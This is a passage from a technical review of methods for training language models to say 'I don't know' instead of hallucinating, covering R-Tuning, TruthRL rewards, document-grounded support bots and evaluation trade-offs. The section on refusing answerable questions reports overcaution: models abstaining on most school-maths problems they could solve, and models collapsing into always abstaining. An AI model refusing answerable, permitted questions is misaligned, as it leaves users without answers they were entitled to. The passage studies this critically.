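Zhang and colleagues tested R-Tuning on three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, using subjects left out of training, and measured how well each model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons and lost in two. The 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 64.1 to 77.3 on one set of factual questions, while the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 78.1 to 74.6. Zhang and colleagues call abstention a skill that carries over between tasks. That seems a little strong for these results, although training on five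 datasets together did help on a sixth.

### Unfamiliar examples set the default answer

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation of why relabeling works. If a training question is unfamiliar, the pretrained model has no useful association between the question and its answer, so learning that answer is hard. The model can still lower its loss by learning what kind of answer unfamiliar questions tend to have. The best answer that ignores the question is

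$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, y_i),$$

where $y_i$ is the training target for question $i$ and $P$ is a single set of probabilities used for all of the questions. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess", and they propose that the model falls back on it whenever it meets an unfamiliar question later.

When a model doesn't know the answer to a question, it minimizes the next-token loss by matching the frequencies of the training targets. Suppose 100 training questions ask which band made its debut at a club the model doesn't know. If the target is "Oasis" for 20 of them and other bands for the other 80, the model should learn to name Oasis for about a fifth of unfamiliar clubs. If all 100 targets are "I don't know", it should learn to abstain.

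To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with options A to D. In one training set, the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, the answers to familiar questions were still spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. On familiar test questions, both models favored the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards an even spread and the second's towards half B and half C.

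They ran a more practical version on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, measuring unfamiliarity by how many of 12 sampled answers were wrong.

| Training targets | Response to unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| The right answer to every question | Increasingly wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, right answers for the rest | Increasingly "I don't know" |
| As many "I don't know" targets, but not matched to familiarity | A mixture that didn't depend on familiarity |

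The last row is the important control. A model trained on many "I don't know" responses will learn to say it, but will learn when to say it only if the training targets match what it knows. A list of abstention examples made for one model may therefore work badly for another.

The results are also relevant to training sets that supply missing facts. Training a model on several hundred questions about obscure clubs, each with a band's name as the answer, teaches it to name a band whenever it doesn't recognize a club. This is the guessing habit that Gekhman and colleagues suspected. The strength of the effect in current models is uncertain, because Llama 2 7B is an old, small model and the test questions resembled the training questions.

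Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used a gradient-based tracing method to find the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that most influenced abstention. They replaced the responses in these examples with abstentions worded in different ways. Four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters then abstained more often on new questions with no known answer, and the increase was larger than when the researchers rewrote random examples. Deleting the same examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects.

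In one example, the user asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the original response confidently compared them in general terms. A developer could look for such responses in an existing training set before writing new examples.

### Rewarding abstention directly

In reinforcement learning, the reward determines whether a model should guess or abstain when it doesn't know the answer. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also scored −3, the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, it increasingly abstained on them. A random guess among four options scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. So, at least in this setting, changing the reward alone can make a model abstain instead of guessing.

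In the same paper, models used as graders also gave unfamiliar answers a default grade, and accepted them as correct if all the unfamiliar answers in their training had been correct. Kang and colleagues found that grading answers too high did more harm than grading them too low, so an automatic grader should be strict with unfamiliar answers.

Wei and colleagues' method, TruthRL, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which is OpenAI's rule with a threshold of 0.5. It compares each attempt's score with the average for its group, much as in Ma and Hewitt's experiment. Suppose eight attempts at the Boardwalk question contain five wrong answers and three abstentions. If both scored −1, all eight attempts would have the same score and the model would learn nothing from them. With TruthRL's rewards, the average is −0.625, so training makes the abstentions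 more probable and the wrong answers less probable. If some attempts are right, training still makes abstentions more probable as long as wrong answers outnumber right ones.

The researchers trained on one set of factual questions, CRAG, and tested on it and three others. The table shows the average results for Llama 3.1 8B on the other three, without retrieval.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, of questions attempted |
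|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 55.9% | 14.6% | 34.5% |
| Fine-tuning on right answers | 23.5% | 76.5% | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" targets | 17.9% | 31.5% | 50.7% | 36.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstaining costs a point | 34.7% | 65.3% | 0.0% | 34.7% |
| TruthRL | 28.4% | 21.9% | 49.7% | 56.4% |

Fine-tuning with "I don't know" targets and TruthRL both led the model to abstain on about half of the questions, but the model trained with TruthRL was far better at choosing which ones. After fine-tuning, the model was right on 36.2% of the questions it attempted, hardly more than before any training. TruthRL probably did better because it always grades the model's current answers, while the fine-tuning targets are based on what the model could do before training. Wei and colleagues give the same explanation for why results got slightly worse when they added records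 of which questions the model didn't know before training to TruthRL's rewards.

The other model they tested, Qwen2.5 7B, lost more right answers as it became more cautious. On average over all four sets, its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, but its right answers also fell from 22.7% to 18.6%. The researchers ran the competing methods themselves, and all four sets contain fairly similar questions, so TruthRL's lead may not be as large elsewhere.

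### Choosing how cautious the model should be

Wei and colleagues also changed the reward for abstaining. If that reward is $r$ and the model's answer is correct with probability $p$, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when $p - (1-p) > r$, or $p > (1+r)/2$. These results are for Llama on CRAG, with retrieved documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
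|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The conclusion that a reward of zero is best depends on the scoring method, which subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones. If each wrong answer subtracts three points instead of one, the most cautious model scores highest, with 3.1 points per 100 questions against −1.6 for the middle model.

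*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed reward builds a single threshold into the model. A developer with several uses in mind might therefore need several models. Alternatively, the model can state a confidence $c$ with each answer, and the developer can choose the threshold afterwards. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a reward for this, $v - (c - v)^2$, where $v$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when $c$ equals $p$, so overstating confidence lowers it.

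Reinforcement learning can also produce a model that always abstains, a failure that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* notes from earlier work. If the model abstains in all eight attempts at a question, they all score the same, so comparing them doesn't train the model to start answering again. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tries to prevent this by rewarding abstention less on questions that the model can probably answer, and by lowering the reward further when the model abstains too often.

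### Unanswerable questions in customer support

When a system answers from documents, the search may return the wrong page, and then the model should abstain even if the question is easy. Lewis, White and colleagues (2025), in *Winning Big with Small Models*, trained Llama 3 8B to answer questions about a Samsung television from its user manual. They started with 416 questions and answers that the model wrote from the manual and GPT-4o corrected. They then copied 100 of the questions, replaced the right passage with a random one, and had the model write a specific abstention. For a question about how to select Dynamic mode, the new target answer was that the supplied section contained nothing about selecting it.

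The same question therefore appeared once with a useful passage and an answer, and once with a useless passage and an abstention. Only the passage differed, so the model couldn't use the question alone to learn when to abstain.

Three people rated the responses to 100 questions. Half of the questions came from online forums, and the manual could answer fewer than half of those. "Hallucination" here means anything in a response that isn't in the manual.

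| Model | Hallucinations | Wrongful "I don't know" | Correct "I don't know" | All good responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B before training | 13 | 0 | 24 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 1 | 29 | 88 |
| Trained on the 416 questions | 7 | 0 | 26 | 82 |
| Trained with the 100 unanswerable questions added | 6 | 0 | 31 | 91 |

The final model did significantly better than the original, but most of the reduction in hallucinations came with the 416 ordinary questions. The 100 added questions removed only one hallucination. They mainly produced more correct abstentions and fewer minor faults, and the rise from 82 to 91 good responses could be due to chance. There were no wrongful abstentions, which is encouraging, but with at most about 70 answerable questions, the true rate could still be around 4%.

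In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) also found that documents help models notice when information is missing. They asked 27 models about features added to the game *Minecraft* after the documents were written. Adding one round of retrieval made models more likely to acknowledge that they lacked the information in 38 of 40 setups. Letting models request more searches made them less likely to do so than with one round in 30 of the 40 setups, and barely improved accuracy on answerable questions.

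A false denial that something exists can look like an abstention. When asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, Qwen3 32B replied that no such item existed, although the armor gives four points. Thakur and colleagues count this as a separate kind of failure, because the model had no grounds for denying that the item exists. Without retrieval, letting models think before answering made such denials more common, and 8 of 13 models admitted not knowing significantly less often. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a similar result from a large benchmark, where fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention 24% worse. A developer who adds reasoning examples to improve recall should therefore test abstention again.

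### Refusing questions the model could answer

The main drawback of abstention training is that the model also stops answering questions it would have got right. When Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3 to abstain on questions it had answered incorrectly, it also abstained on more than a quarter of the questions it used to answer correctly.

The worst result in Wei and colleagues' experiments was on school mathematics, which none of the training covered. Llama 3.1 8B solved 83.0% of the problems before training. After fine-tuning with "I don't know" targets, its abstentions carried over to these new questions, and it abstained on 91.3% and solved 2.4%. When trained with TruthRL instead, it solved 84.6%, answered 12.7% wrongly and abstained on 2.7%.

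Reporting only the hallucination rate would have hidden this, because wrong answers in mathematics fell from 16.3% to 6.4%. Reports should therefore always give the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together. Dividing the right answers lost by the wrong answers removed then gives the penalty for a wrong answer at which the training breaks even.

| Training | Test | Right answers lost | Wrong answers removed | Break-even penalty |
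|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" targets | Three factual sets | 11.6 points | 24.5 points | 0.5 |
| TruthRL | Three factual sets | 1.1 points | 34.0 points | 0.03 |
| "I don't know" targets | School mathematics | 80.6 points | 9.9 points | 8.1 |

On the factual questions, the "I don't know" targets were worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a right answer does good. In mathematics, they were worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than eight times as much harm as a right answer does good.

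The developer should also check how the model responded to each question. Held-out known facts, including the less securely known ones, are useful here because every abstention on them is a mistake.

To limit how often the model abstains on answerable questions, the training set needs answerable questions of the same kinds as the unanswerable ones. *Abstain-R1* (2026) starts from roughly equal numbers of each. An even split won't help if the unanswerable questions all share a subject or style, because the model could then learn to abstain on any question with that subject or style.

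### Whether abstention only hides the error

One objection to training a model to say "I don't know" is that it doesn't correct the model's knowledge. This is true, and a user who needs the answer still doesn't have it. The objection is strongest when the model has learned the fact but fails to recall it, because training it to abstain could suppress an answer that rewording the question or some reasoning would have brought out.

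But a user who reads "I don't know" can look elsewhere, whereas one who reads "The Smiths" has no reason to check it. A system can also search for documents when the model abstains. *Abstain-R1* trains the model to follow each abstention with a clarifying question or a short note on what information is missing.

Abstentions also make gaps in the model's knowledge easier to find. A developer can search the system's logs for abstentions, but has to check every confident answer to find the hallucinations.

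It therefore makes sense to add abstention examples last. The developer first adds the important missing facts and trains the model to recall the facts it already has. They then test the model again and write "I don't know" targets only for the questions it still can't answer. Whenever the developer adds a fact, they also have to remove any old abstention examples that conflict with it. If one training example answers the Boardwalk question with "Oasis" and another answers it with "I don't know", the loss is lowest when the model gives each response half the time.
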